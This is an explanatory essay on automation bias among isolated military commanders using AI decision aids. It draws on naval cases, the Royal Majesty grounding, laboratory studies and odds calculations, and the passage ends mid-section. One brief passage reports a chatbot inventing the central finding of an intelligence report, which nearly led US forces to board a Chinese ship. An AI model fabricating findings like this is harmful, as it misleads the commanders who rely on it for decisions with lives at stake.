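# How AI decision aids change the judgment of isolated commanders

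## Decision aids and the people who command alone

A decision aid is a system that describes a situation, ranks options or recommends an action while a person keeps the authority to decide. The US military has used such systems in air defence since the 1980s, and advances in AI have extended their use to intelligence, targeting and planning. For more than thirty years, psychologists and engineers have studied how a machine's advice changes a person's judgment. This effect matters most when the person decides alone or nearly alone, because nobody else is in a position to notice a mistake.

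A destroyer protecting an aircraft carrier in the Red Sea might detect an unknown aircraft at 10,000 feet, flying towards the carrier at 340 knots. *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* (Ziezulewicz, 2025) quotes a former destroyer captain whose first thought about such a contact would be a friendly F/A-18 jet, which other systems on the ship would soon confirm. But once Houthi forces in Yemen began launching drones at shipping in late 2023, an enemy drone could appear at the same bearing and range, perhaps a little lower, and sailors or radar systems could swap the two tracks (the system's running records of each contact). The combat system attaches an identity to each track, and the captain has to decide whether to act on it, at the risk of killing a friendly crew by firing or losing the carrier by waiting.

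A contact travelling at 340 knots from 30 nautical miles away arrives in a little over five minutes. Ballistic missiles leave far less time. In *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*, Nieberg (2024) reported that Commander Jeremy Robertson, captain of the destroyer USS Carney during eight months of these attacks, put the whole sequence at "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds". In that time the crew had to work out whether the missile was inbound, whether it was within range of the ship's weapons and whether any sailor was out on deck. Robertson said this required complete confidence in the watch officers, their teams and the ship's systems. A captain who has to rely on a system that much has little chance to check it.

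### What the aids do

Some decision aids only identify contacts, for example as a drone or a fishing boat. Others rank contacts or targets by importance. A third kind recommends an action, such as engaging a particular contact with a particular battery.

A single system can do all of this, depending on its settings. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system, with the Army's Patriot. When either system is in manual identification mode, a person labels each track as friend, unknown or hostile, using its location, speed, electronic emissions and response to IFF, the radio query that separates friend from foe. In automatic identification mode, the system assigns the label. Patriot's semi-automatic engagement mode also ranks the threatening targets for a person to engage. In fully automatic mode, the system fires at whatever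 meets its preset criteria unless a person halts it. It is then no longer a decision aid, because the person can only veto its decisions.

People tend to over-rely on aids more when the aids issue specific recommendations than when they support analysis, according to a review by Parasuraman and Manzey cited in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026). In practice, the boundaries between types of aid are hard to keep. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) sorted the tasks advertised for a mostly American set of products into awareness, planning and prediction, and found that developers often sell one product for several of them.

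The most widespread American example in 2026 is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which merges sensor feeds and intelligence into a common picture and speeds up the choice of targets. It had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes what a system of this type can show an officer who directs artillery for an army corps on one screen: a description of the likely threats, a ranking of which to engage first and a recommendation of the units best able to do it. It also cites Ukraine's Delta and Israel's Gospel and Lavender, which mostly support targeting.

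Armed forces are also still buying aids that only describe the situation. Five American destroyers are due to get AI that detects vessels, according to Naval Today's *Five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers to get AI vessel detection tech* (2026). Peck's *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) reports that the Pentagon is looking for software that merges radar, satellite and intelligence data into a constantly updated picture of missile threats, because its existing tools struggle to tell closely spaced objects apart. COA-GPT, an experimental system that Gallitelli examines in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025), is at the other end of the range because it generates several complete courses of action for a commander to choose from.

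### Three forms of isolation

An isolated commander is someone who must make a decision when no one else can question it in time. This isolation can have quite different causes.

The most obvious kind of isolation is physical. The pilot of a single-seat jet and the officer who has the bridge at night both read a display that nobody else is reading. They can check it only against another instrument or by looking out of the window, and they may be exhausted. Babick writes in *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027* that watchstanders on destroyers often work six hours on and six hours off for weeks.

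A commander may also have a full crew but no superior within reach. Submarines and remote missile batteries are the usual examples, but any warship can end up in this position. Babick writes that a ship can lose contact because of orders to limit emissions, poor satellite geometry, enemy interference or broken equipment. Transmitting can also show an enemy where the ship is. Babick concludes that AI on a warship must run on the ship's own hardware. This is sound engineering, but it means that when the link drops, the captain can still consult the aid but not the admiral's staff, and the aid may be the only second opinion available. Babick wants sailors to trust such tools, "but not so much that they stop thinking for themselves".

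The third form is the least obvious because the captain is surrounded by people. Between 10 and 20 sailors stand watch in a destroyer's combat information centre, the compartment from which the crew fights the ship. If all of them take a contact's identity from the same label, their agreement gives the captain only one piece of evidence. The captain lacks an independent check, meaning a second judgment that someone formed from different information, or before learning the first judgment or the aid's advice. Other ships may not supply one either. Warships share their tracks over a datalink, Link 16. The former captain whom Ziezulewicz interviewed explained that one participant can force an identity onto a track even if someone else disagrees, so four ships showing "hostile" may all be relying on one person's opinion.

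This last form comes in degrees. A sailor who listens to electronic emissions or talks to the pilots by radio has separate information, but it may not reach the captain in time.

### Following and refusing

Automation bias means relying on an automated cue instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. It leads to two kinds of mistake.

An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not report it. Aegis, for instance, has a setting that hides tracks that match preset criteria for clutter, the false radar returns produced by weather and similar sources. If that setting hid a real missile and the crew, seeing a clean screen, overlooked other signs of it, that would be an omission error. A commission error is following wrong advice from the aid even though other available information contradicts it.

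People also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which is rejecting sound advice because it comes from a machine. Dietvorst and colleagues studied it in 2015, and later work has found that people discount or override an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it demonstrably outperforms human judgment. Calibrated reliance lies between the two errors and means following an aid when it is likely to be right and overriding it when it is likely to be wrong.

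The table sets out the possible outcomes, with invented examples from the destroyer.

| | The captain follows the advice | The captain rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | The aid labels a low, fast contact as a cruise missile. The captain fires and destroys it. | The aid labels a contact as a returning friendly jet. The captain, who has never trusted the software, fires and hits the jet. If distrust of the machine was the reason, this is algorithm aversion. |
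| **The advice is wrong** | The aid labels a returning jet as a drone. The pilot is answering on the expected radio channel, but the captain fires. This is a commission error. | The aid labels an airliner as hostile. The captain sees that it is climbing along a published air route and holds fire. |

Omission errors belong in the lower left cell if an aid's silence counts as advice that nothing is wrong. But the cells record only outcomes, which can have different causes. A captain may reject correct advice because the other evidence pointed the other way. A crew can also fail to use correct information without distrusting it, as in 1988, when the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner that they had reported as descending while their Aegis system showed it climbing.

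A single mistake proves little, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose an aid identifies 90% of contacts correctly and an officer working without it identifies 80%. Assume that every contact is either friend or enemy and that their mistakes are unrelated. Over 1,000 contacts, they will disagree about 260. The aid will be right in 180 of those cases (0.9 × 0.2 × 1,000) and the officer in 80 (0.1 × 0.8 × 1,000). An officer with no other information does best by always deferring to the aid, even though this means overriding their own correct judgment 80 times. To do better, the officer needs to recognize some of those 80 cases in advance, for example by knowing that this aid confuses drones with jets at certain heights.

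In another 20 cases both are wrong and agree, so no disagreement alerts anyone to the error. That number assumes the officer has formed a separate view. If the officer just reads the label off the screen, both will be wrong in 100 cases and they will never disagree. A room full of people relying on the same display has this problem.

### What "a human decides" leaves open

In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, writing about the use of AI in the war with Iran, promised that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco open their study with this statement. The promise covers who gives the order, but not how much of the judgment behind it came from a person.

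Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that these aids structure a decision before the human enters it. In their illustration, a system merges intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts, then shows analysts a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level and an estimate of harm to civilians. An analyst picks one and asks for ways to strike it. If the system had weighed 400 sites and listed ten, the analyst would still choose among the ten, but no person would have decided to leave out the other 390, and the analyst probably could not say what they were. Rosen and Anderson-Samways add that the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover such aids, on the presumption that they leave human judgment intact.

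That presumption is weak. Kahn and colleagues cite a researcher who concluded that a semi-automatic system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, since requiring the crew to confirm every engagement adds nothing if they confirm whatever appears. People can also make every decision in a chain and still act on a machine's mistake. During the Iran war, American commanders prepared to board a Chinese cargo ship because of an intelligence report whose central finding a chatbot had made up, according to CNN reporting summarised in The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report more closely and stopped the operation.

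Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows a cue without consulting available evidence that contradicts it. In the strong form, the person knows of the contrary evidence and follows the cue anyway. A captain who sees the system label an aircraft "hostile" and fires without asking whether it has answered the radio shows the weak form. A captain who has heard that it answered, but fires because the system is usually right, shows the strong form. Jovchevski and colleagues regard the weak form as something close to negligence. They call the strong form deference, which means treating the system's judgment as more authoritative than one's own.

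Their main example of deference comes from medicine. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without AI assistance. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts replaced their own assessment with the AI's. The switch improved accuracy in 29 cases and turned a correct assessment into a wrong one in 38.

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can actually do, however confident the user feels. This answers the objection that these experts may have been unsure of themselves, and that an unsure person is rational to defer to a good system. They imagine a loan officer who hesitantly judges an applicant creditworthy but accepts the scoring system's "high risk" label, despite knowing that the system has seen too few applicants of this kind. They also cite an experiment by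 Klingbeil and colleagues in which players judged from a partner's record whether the partner would cooperate. Among players who thought cooperation very unlikely, 6% of the control group chose to cooperate, compared with 44% of those who received advice to cooperate labelled as coming from an AI. The same advice attributed to an expert made no significant difference.

The reply only partly succeeds. As the arithmetic above shows, deferring to a better judge can be the right policy and still produce regular errors, so the pathologists' 38 bad switches do not by themselves establish bias. The loan officer is stronger evidence of bias, because that person set aside a specific reason to doubt the system in that case. The game shows that an AI label can sway people who already had a fairly firm view, though its players were not commanders and no lives depended on their choices.

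The most important part of the definition for isolated commanders is the condition that a person with the right expertise could have recognised the contrary evidence without unreasonable burden. Jovchevski and colleagues therefore do not apply the term "bias" to Israeli analysts who reportedly approved Lavender's targets after a few seconds each. They write that if the analysts had no time to verify anything, the killings were a wrongful use of the system. By the same standard, a captain who has nine seconds and fires on a false label may not be biased, and the fault would lie with whoever set the rules and the pace. The distinction matters in practice because a prompt to check the radio log could help a captain who had not thought of looking, but would do little for one who had already looked and deferred to the aid. A captain with only nine seconds would have no time to read the log.

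## How an aid replaces checking

People stop checking an aid even when they have hours to do so. Psychologists began studying this in the 1980s and 1990s in cockpits and on ships' bridges, where the automation of the time followed fixed rules and did not learn from data.

A good aid is right nearly every time, so people who put effort into checking it rarely find an error. They gradually check less often, give more attention to other work, and come to treat the absence of an alert as a sign that all is well.

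Each of these steps can be reasonable. Suppose something goes wrong on one watch in 100, and the aid alerts the officer to 94% of problems and never raises a false alarm. On a watch with no alert, the chance that something is wrong is only about 0.06%, or one in 1,650 (0.01 × 0.06, divided by 0.01 × 0.06 + 0.99). An officer could skip the check for years without harm. But this calculation assumes that the aid is working. If it has lost a sensor and can no longer raise an alert, the chance on a watch with no alert is still 1%. The officer cannot tell whether a silent aid is working without checking something else.

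Automation has also made checking harder. In *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, Kathleen Mosier (2009), a psychologist who studied cockpits for NASA, explains that early pilots judged height and position by looking outside, and experienced ones did so by intuition. Modern pilots read precise figures from displays. They can trust those figures as long as the displays agree with one another and with what the aircraft should be doing, but checking this takes deliberate analysis because a simple display can hide a complicated system.

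Mosier's example is the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in 1992. The pilots apparently meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the control unit was in a different mode, in which their setting of "-33" meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft hit mountainous terrain several miles short of the airport. Catching the mistake required comparing the number with the mode.

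### What students missed with an aid

Skitka measured lost vigilance most directly in *Automation*, a late-1990s report to NASA. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint on a map. There were 100 of these events in all.

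Half of the students had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong directive for another six. Skitka therefore rates it 94% reliable in each respect. The students knew that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events that the aid handled properly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
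| Events missed, out of the six that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong directives followed, out of six | 3.92 | None given |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while those without it missed 3%. Both groups faced the same six events on the same screen, so general inattention cannot explain the gap. The aided students also followed about two-thirds of the wrong directives, although an accurate gauge or map on the same screen contradicted every one. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

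Excessive faith in the aid does not explain this either. The students relied heavily on it, but on average they believed that it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Those who felt that the aid made them more accurate, or that it let them hand over responsibility for the gauges, made more errors of both kinds. Skitka asked about these feelings only after the flights, so some students may have been describing what they had just done.

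The experiment gives less support to the idea that people use the attention they save for something else. If the aided students had shifted their effort to the joystick, they should have tracked the target better than the unaided students, but the two groups' tracking did not differ significantly. The groups also rated the work as equally difficult.

### A better average and new errors

Students with the aid averaged 11.18 more correct responses than students without it on the 88 events that the aid handled properly, and 6.19 fewer on the 12 where it failed. Overall, the aided group averaged 4.99 more correct responses, but it made mistakes that the other group hardly ever made.

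The aid does more harm than good if an error on one of the 12 failures is more than about 1.8 times as harmful as an error on an ordinary event (11.18 ÷ 6.19 = 1.8). A ship's crew might accept many slow identifications of fishing boats to avoid firing on one airliner. An average score that counts every contact equally would not reflect that preference.

The same figures show that the students improved little on the aid. Someone who always followed it would have scored 88 out of 100, and the students averaged 88.67. On average, they responded correctly to 5.64 of the 12 events where the aid failed, but wrongly to 4.97 of the 88 where following it would have been correct.

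On the unannounced events, Skitka counted any button press as noticing, even if it was the wrong button. This helps explain why the unaided students were almost perfect on those events but scored only 82% on the ordinary ones. The same rule applied to both groups, so the contrast between 2.44 misses with the aid and 0.18 without it still holds. But the rule probably makes the aid's overall advantage look smaller than it was.

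### Not looking or not believing

A student who followed a wrong directive may not have looked at the gauge, which would be the weak form of automation bias, or may have seen the gauge and believed the aid anyway, which would be the strong form.

Skitka tried to separate the two explanations with written scenarios. Seventy students imagined being pilots who hear a bang and smell smoke. The computer reports a fire in engine 1 and recommends shutting it down, but the gauges show engine 1 as normal and engine 2 as failing. The students chose between the engines 18 times. Each time they learned how reliable the computer and the gauges were, from 50% to 90%, and whether the nearest airport was close or far. Skitka scored a choice as +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. Both sources had the same range of reliabilities, so an average of zero would mean no overall preference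 for either.

The average was 0.01. Most students chose whichever source was more reliable, and they split about evenly when the two were equally reliable. The average was −0.01 among 69 other students given a scenario about a car with a suspected engine fault, and 0.04 among 61 more given one about a nuclear reactor. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors mainly because they do not look for contrary evidence, and that they weigh it fairly once they have it.

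That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect because none of these studies recorded where anybody looked. The students were given the contradiction and the reliability figures in writing, and had no aircraft to fly. The average also masks differences between people. In the engine scenario, the students formed two clusters, one favouring the computer and the other favouring the gauges about as strongly.

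Students also showed a different bias in the car and reactor scenarios. When one source indicated a need for action, such as shutting down the reactor, and the other indicated that nothing was wrong, they leaned towards the first. In the reactor study, the average was 0.36 in favour of the computer when the computer recommended a shutdown, and 0.38 in favour of the gauges when the gauges indicated a need for one. The bias was stronger when failing to act might release radiation.

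This affects how to interpret the flight experiment, where the aid's errors generally involved directing students to press something when the gauges indicated that they should do nothing or press something else. Some of what looks like obedience to a machine may be a preference for acting. Similarly, a captain who fires on a contact labelled "hostile" could be responding to the label or to the danger of waiting.

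### Pilots who remembered what was not there

Students in a laboratory have little flying experience and nothing at stake, but professional pilots made both kinds of error too. *Automation Bias*, a 1998 paper by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports that pilots of highly automated aircraft made them in flight scenarios that gave opportunities for each.

Mosier and colleagues also tried to make some pilots feel more accountable, but this had no significant effect on performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they dealt with the automation were significantly more likely to double-check it, and they made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern after the experiment, so it does not prove that feeling accountable causes checking. Careful pilots may check more and also describe themselves as accountable. An employer therefore cannot count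 on getting more checking by telling pilots that they will answer for their decisions.

When the pilots explained their decisions, they were also likely to "remember" cues that they would have expected to see but that were absent. A pilot who has acted on a false warning may therefore sincerely report that other instruments confirmed it, so interviews after an incident can make the checking look more thorough than it was. The pilot also loses the chance to learn from the lapse because he or she doesn't remember it.

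Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review combines this work with research on complacency, meaning poor monitoring of automation that a person has come to rely on. They concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention. In the experiments they reviewed, people who only had to monitor the automation usually caught its failures, while those who also had manual tasks missed many more. They found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, and practice alone did not cure complacency. They explained these findings in terms of attention, since a person can look straight at a display and still not take in what it shows.

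Expertise still helps people recognise what contrary evidence means, but it does not guarantee that they will look for it. In another of Skitka's experiments, having a second student at the screen did not reduce the errors either.

### Thirty-three hours on the Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. At 10.25 the next evening it ran onto a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated.

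The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the error to a loose cable. About 52 minutes after departure, the connection to the ship's GPS antenna began to fail. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one using the ship's heading and speed, and did not correct for drift from wind and current. It chirped for one second and displayed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the main console. The installer had not connected an external alarm.

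The autopilot should have detected the change, because the receiver marked its data as invalid. But the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to read that marker, so it kept steering by the false positions. An east-northeasterly wind and the sea carried the ship seventeen miles off its track in about 33 hours. That drift, about half a knot, was much too slow for anyone on the bridge to feel.

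The officers also relied on an alarm that compared the GPS position with the autopilot's dead reckoning and sounded if the two differed by more than 200 metres. In the past, trouble with the GPS signal had usually set it off, so the crew could easily have come to believe that no alarm meant a good GPS position. On this voyage, however, the receiver was also doing dead reckoning, using the same compass and speed log as the autopilot. The alarm stayed silent because the two positions were essentially identical.

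The NTSB calls this a primary/backup inversion, a term from the researchers Wiener and Curry. The letters on the receiver were the primary sign of its condition and the alarm was a backup, but the officers relied on the alarm alone.

Their manual checks had the same weakness. The ship's master, or captain, required the officers to plot its position on a paper chart every hour. They took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart always matched the electronic map. Everything on the bridge that depended on the receiver was consistent and wrong. Mosier recommends that pilots compare cockpit displays, but that check would have worked here only if it had included the two letters or an instrument that did not depend on the receiver.

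The ship had such an instrument, a Loran-C receiver, which finds the ship's position from radio stations on land. After the grounding it showed the correct position, and the NTSB found no evidence that it had malfunctioned earlier. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two systems at 5 and 6 p.m. and found them about a mile apart. If the ship had drifted at a steady rate, the gap would have been around 14 miles by then. The investigators concluded that nobody was deliberately comparing the two systems. The chief officer may have misremembered, as Mosier's pilots did, but testimony after an accident can be wrong for other reasons.

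Up to this point, the officers were making an omission error. From about 6.45 p.m. they also had evidence that contradicted the map.

The chief officer saw a radar contact when and where he expected the buoy marking the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. It was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles away. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye, but he told the master that the ship had passed the entrance buoy, and the master did not ask whether he had actually seen it.

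The second officer took over at 8 p.m. He never found the next buoy but told the master that he had seen it, and later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". His lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights, which ships in the proper lanes do not normally see. Minutes before the grounding, one of them reported blue and white water directly ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but took no action.

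Two other instruments could have warned him. He had set the radar to a range of six miles, and the 12-mile setting would have shown Nantucket. The depth alarm was still at zero, the setting for harbours. At its usual three metres, it might have sounded as much as 40 minutes before the ship ran aground.

Skitka's explanation fits the first 30 hours of the voyage well, since the officers did not check, but it fits the last two hours badly. Lookouts brought contrary evidence to the second officer, who kept relying on the electronic map. He may not have understood what the lights they reported meant, but he knew he had not found the buoy and supposed the radar might have missed it. The NTSB wrote that the officers were "for all intents and purposes, sailing the map display".

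Heavy workload also does not explain the officers' poor monitoring, because they were not struggling to keep up with other tasks. The weather was clear, the sea was calm and the investigators ruled out fatigue. The autopilot's manual had warned that a navigator might lose interest in supervising a system that never went wrong, and this GPS had worked well on the ship for more than three years. Having too little to do may weaken monitoring too.

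The officers' experience did not prevent the grounding either. The master had been at sea for 32 years, and the chief officer had spent 30 of the previous 36 months on the Royal Majesty's bridge. But none of the officers had formal classroom or simulator training on the ship's automated systems. The NTSB blamed overreliance on automation, the lack of training, the design of the equipment and the second officer's inaction. The grounding shows how these causes combined, but not how much each contributed.

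### What AI aids change

Researchers have confirmed that people still make these errors with AI aids. Kahn and colleagues link automation bias in users of AI and autonomous systems to harms ranging from false legal accusations to deaths.

More recent experiments challenge Skitka's conclusion that people weigh contrary evidence fairly once they see it. Rosbach's pathologists had already judged the samples themselves when they replaced correct assessments with the AI's wrong ones, and some of Klingbeil's players followed AI advice that contradicted a record they had seen.

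The old and new findings may differ because the tasks did. Skitka's students had exact reliability figures for two sources that contradicted each other. A pathologist estimating the share of tumour cells has only an uncertain impression to compare with the AI's number, and does not know how reliable the AI is on that sample. Most commanders are more like the pathologist, because nobody can give them a dependable accuracy figure for an aid used against a new enemy.

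AI aids can also remove the means of checking. Skitka's students had gauges they knew were accurate, and the Royal Majesty had a working Loran-C. An officer who sees only the merged picture from a system such as Maven may have no separate instrument to check it against. A second screen showing the same merged data would be no more useful than the hourly plots on the Royal Majesty's chart.

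## How advice moves a judgment

An officer who examines all the evidence can still reach a different judgment because of the aid. The officer may move an estimate towards the advice, act on less evidence than before, or consider fewer courses of action. All three changes can improve a decision, since good advice is itself evidence. They do harm when they are larger or smaller than the advice justifies.

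### Moving an estimate

Researchers measure the first effect with the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance between a person's first estimate and the advice that the person moves after seeing the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an officer estimates that a contact will reach the ship in 10 minutes. The aid gives 5 minutes, and the officer settles on 8. The weight of advice is (8 − 10) ÷ (5 − 10), or 0.4. An officer who ignored the aid would score 0, and one who adopted its figure would score 1.

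The best weight for an officer to give an aid's advice depends on how accurate each of them is. If their errors are unrelated, the weight that gives the smallest error on average is 0.5 when the two are equally accurate and 0.8 when the aid's typical error is half the officer's.

In an experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people revised their forecasts after seeing advice. They gave an average weight of 0.41 to a personal AI and 0.44 to a human expert, and their final forecasts were more accurate on average. The weight is the change in a person's forecast divided by the gap between their first forecast and the advice, so it is unstable when that gap is small. For example, an officer who first estimates 10 minutes, sees advice of 9.5 and settles on 9 would have a weight of 2. The researchers therefore left out small gaps and limited every weight to between 0 and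 1. When they used a method that gives large gaps more influence, the human expert's weight rose to 0.55.

The formula also needs a first estimate, made before the person sees the advice. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes the usual experimental design, in which a person makes a prediction, sees the advice and then makes a final decision. If the advice comes first, nobody can calculate its weight. For example, an officer might see "5 minutes" on the screen and then estimate 8. If the officer would have said 8 without the advice, its weight is 0, but if the officer would have said 11, its weight is 0.5. A combat system that labels a track as soon as it appears creates the same problem, so nobody can tell from the ship's records how much the label changed the captain's judgment.

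When the answer is a choice rather than a number, some researchers count how often people switch to the advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls the switch fraction. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy. They changed their answer in 33% of the trials where an AI disagreed with them, and in 0.3% of those where it agreed.

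### What a "hostile" label is worth

How much a label should count depends on how likely the contact was to be hostile before the label appeared. It also depends on the aid's hit rate, meaning the share of hostile contacts that it labels "hostile", and its false-alarm rate, meaning the share of harmless contacts that it gives the same label. The ideal calculation is simplest in odds:

odds after the label = odds before the label × (hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

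Suppose one in ten contacts of a certain kind is hostile, so the odds that a contact is hostile are 1 to 9. The aid has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, so it is nine times as likely to label a hostile contact "hostile" as a harmless one. The label therefore multiplies the odds by 9, which makes them even. A contact labelled "hostile" is as likely to be harmless as hostile, although the aid is right 90% of the time.

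Counting contacts gives the same result. Out of 100 contacts, 10 are hostile and 90 are harmless. The aid labels 9 of the hostile ones and 9 of the harmless ones "hostile". Half of its 18 "hostile" labels are therefore wrong, compared with only 1 of its 82 "harmless" labels.

Further evidence changes the odds in the same way. If hostile aircraft fail to answer the radio five times as often as friendly ones, silence raises the odds that an aircraft is hostile from even to 5 to 1. This holds only if the aid did not already use the silence in choosing its label. Otherwise the captain counts the same evidence twice.

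Whether to fire at even odds depends on how bad each mistake would be. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard rule, which is to act when the odds exceed the harm of acting wrongly divided by the harm of wrongly failing to act. A captain who considers shooting down a friendly jet four times as bad as letting a drone through should require odds above 4 to 1. The label alone would not be enough, but the captain could fire once the radio silence had raised the odds to 5 to 1. If letting the contact through would be ten times as bad as firing wrongly, the odds need only exceed 1 to 10, so the label alone justifies firing.

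The label therefore reduces how much other evidence the captain needs. If both mistakes are equally bad, a captain who starts with odds of 1 to 9 for "hostile" needs other evidence that favours it by more than 9 to 1. The label brings the odds to even, so any further evidence for "hostile" is enough. Lowering the decision threshold in this way is part of using advice correctly. But a captain who normally requires overall odds of 4 to 1 would be wrong to fire at even odds because a machine had recommended it.

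### How closely people follow the ideal

*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) reports three experiments with 113 adults at an Australian university. Participants judged whether a random-dot image was mostly orange or mostly blue, when the true mix was about 52 to 48. In some trials an aid gave its answer first, and the researchers told participants that it was right 93% of the time. The researchers could not calculate a weight of advice, so they compared each person's choices with and without the aid.

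If the two colours are equally common, a person who sees "orange" from this aid should answer "blue" only when the dots favour blue by more than about 13 to 1 (0.93 ÷ 0.07). Participants shifted their thresholds in the right direction, but only by about half the ideal amount. Their accuracy rose from about 84% to about 90%, and they could have reached 93% by copying the aid every time. Awarding points for correct answers did not change this pattern.

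In two of the experiments, the aid also displayed a number showing how strong its evidence was. Participants who saw the number did no better than those who saw only the colour. This is a reason to doubt that officers will make good use of the confidence levels that targeting systems display beside each target.

*Leaving money on the table* reports a similar experiment with 127 people. Their use of the aid fell furthest short of the ideal when the aid was most reliable and the task was hardest, which is when it could have helped them most.

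Bartlett and McCarley's participants relied on their aid too little, whereas Skitka's students followed two-thirds of their aid's wrong directives. The tasks explain much of the difference. Skitka's students had gauges that were always right, so they should have ignored any directive that contradicted a gauge. Bartlett and McCarley's participants had only a faint impression of some dots, so they should have relied almost entirely on the aid. Both groups gave the aid some weight, but did not adjust that weight enough to the quality of their other evidence.

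How sure people are beforehand also matters, in a way that the ideal does not predict. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (the data-generating process behind the advice), Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 Americans photographs of 160 faces. Participants stated the probability that each person was over 21, saw an AI's recommendation and could then revise their answer. The AI said "over 21" for 83% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who were not, so that recommendation should multiply the odds that a person was over 21 by about 2.8.

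Participants who initially put the probability at 10% or less gave an average of 2.5%. An "over 21" recommendation should have raised this average to about 7%, but it rose to 32%. Those who started between 40% and 50% should have moved by about 24 percentage points, but moved by only 8. People who were already fairly confident hardly moved when the AI agreed with them, although its agreement was also evidence.

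The large jump may be partly reasonable. The participants' first answers leaned the right way only 62% of the time, so many who felt nearly certain were probably overconfident, and the formula treats their stated certainty as accurate. Overconfidence does not explain why undecided people changed their answers so little. Ignorance of the AI's accuracy does not explain it either, because the researchers gave half the participants its success rates in every round, and that half revised their answers in much the same way as the rest.

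The same pattern could change a captain's decision to fire. Suppose a captain is 97.5% sure that a contact is friendly, and failing to stop a missile would be ten times as bad as firing on a friendly contact. The captain should fire if the probability that the contact is hostile exceeds about 9%. A "hostile" label from an aid as weak as this AI should raise that probability from 2.5% to 7%, so the captain should hold fire. A captain whose estimate shifted as much as the average participant's would reach 32% and fire.

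### Counting the same evidence twice

Professionals make errors in combining evidence too. Agarwal and colleagues had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and compared the results with the combined opinion of five chest specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, they moved their assessments towards them but on average became no more accurate, because gains in some cases offset losses in others. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI gave a disease a very low probability and reduced it when the AI gave an intermediate one. They also helped radiologists who were unsure, but made those who were highly confident that a disease was absent less accurate.

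Agarwal and colleagues traced the pattern to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's reading too little weight relative to their own, and they treated the two readings as independent although both came from the same X-ray. If a radiologist and an AI both notice the same faint shadow, that is less evidence than two independent findings would be.

The second error, counting shared evidence twice, is more dangerous. Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that it can make decisions worse than having no aid, while giving an aid too little weight cannot do so by itself. Suppose a contact's speed raises a captain's odds that it is hostile from 1:9 to 1:3. If the aid labels the contact hostile based only on that speed, the odds should stay at 1:3. A captain who treats the label as new evidence and multiplies the odds by 9 will reach 3:1.

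### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

People can also decline to judge until they know more. On a warship, this might mean leaving a track labelled "unknown". *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether advice makes people less willing to withhold judgment. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong.

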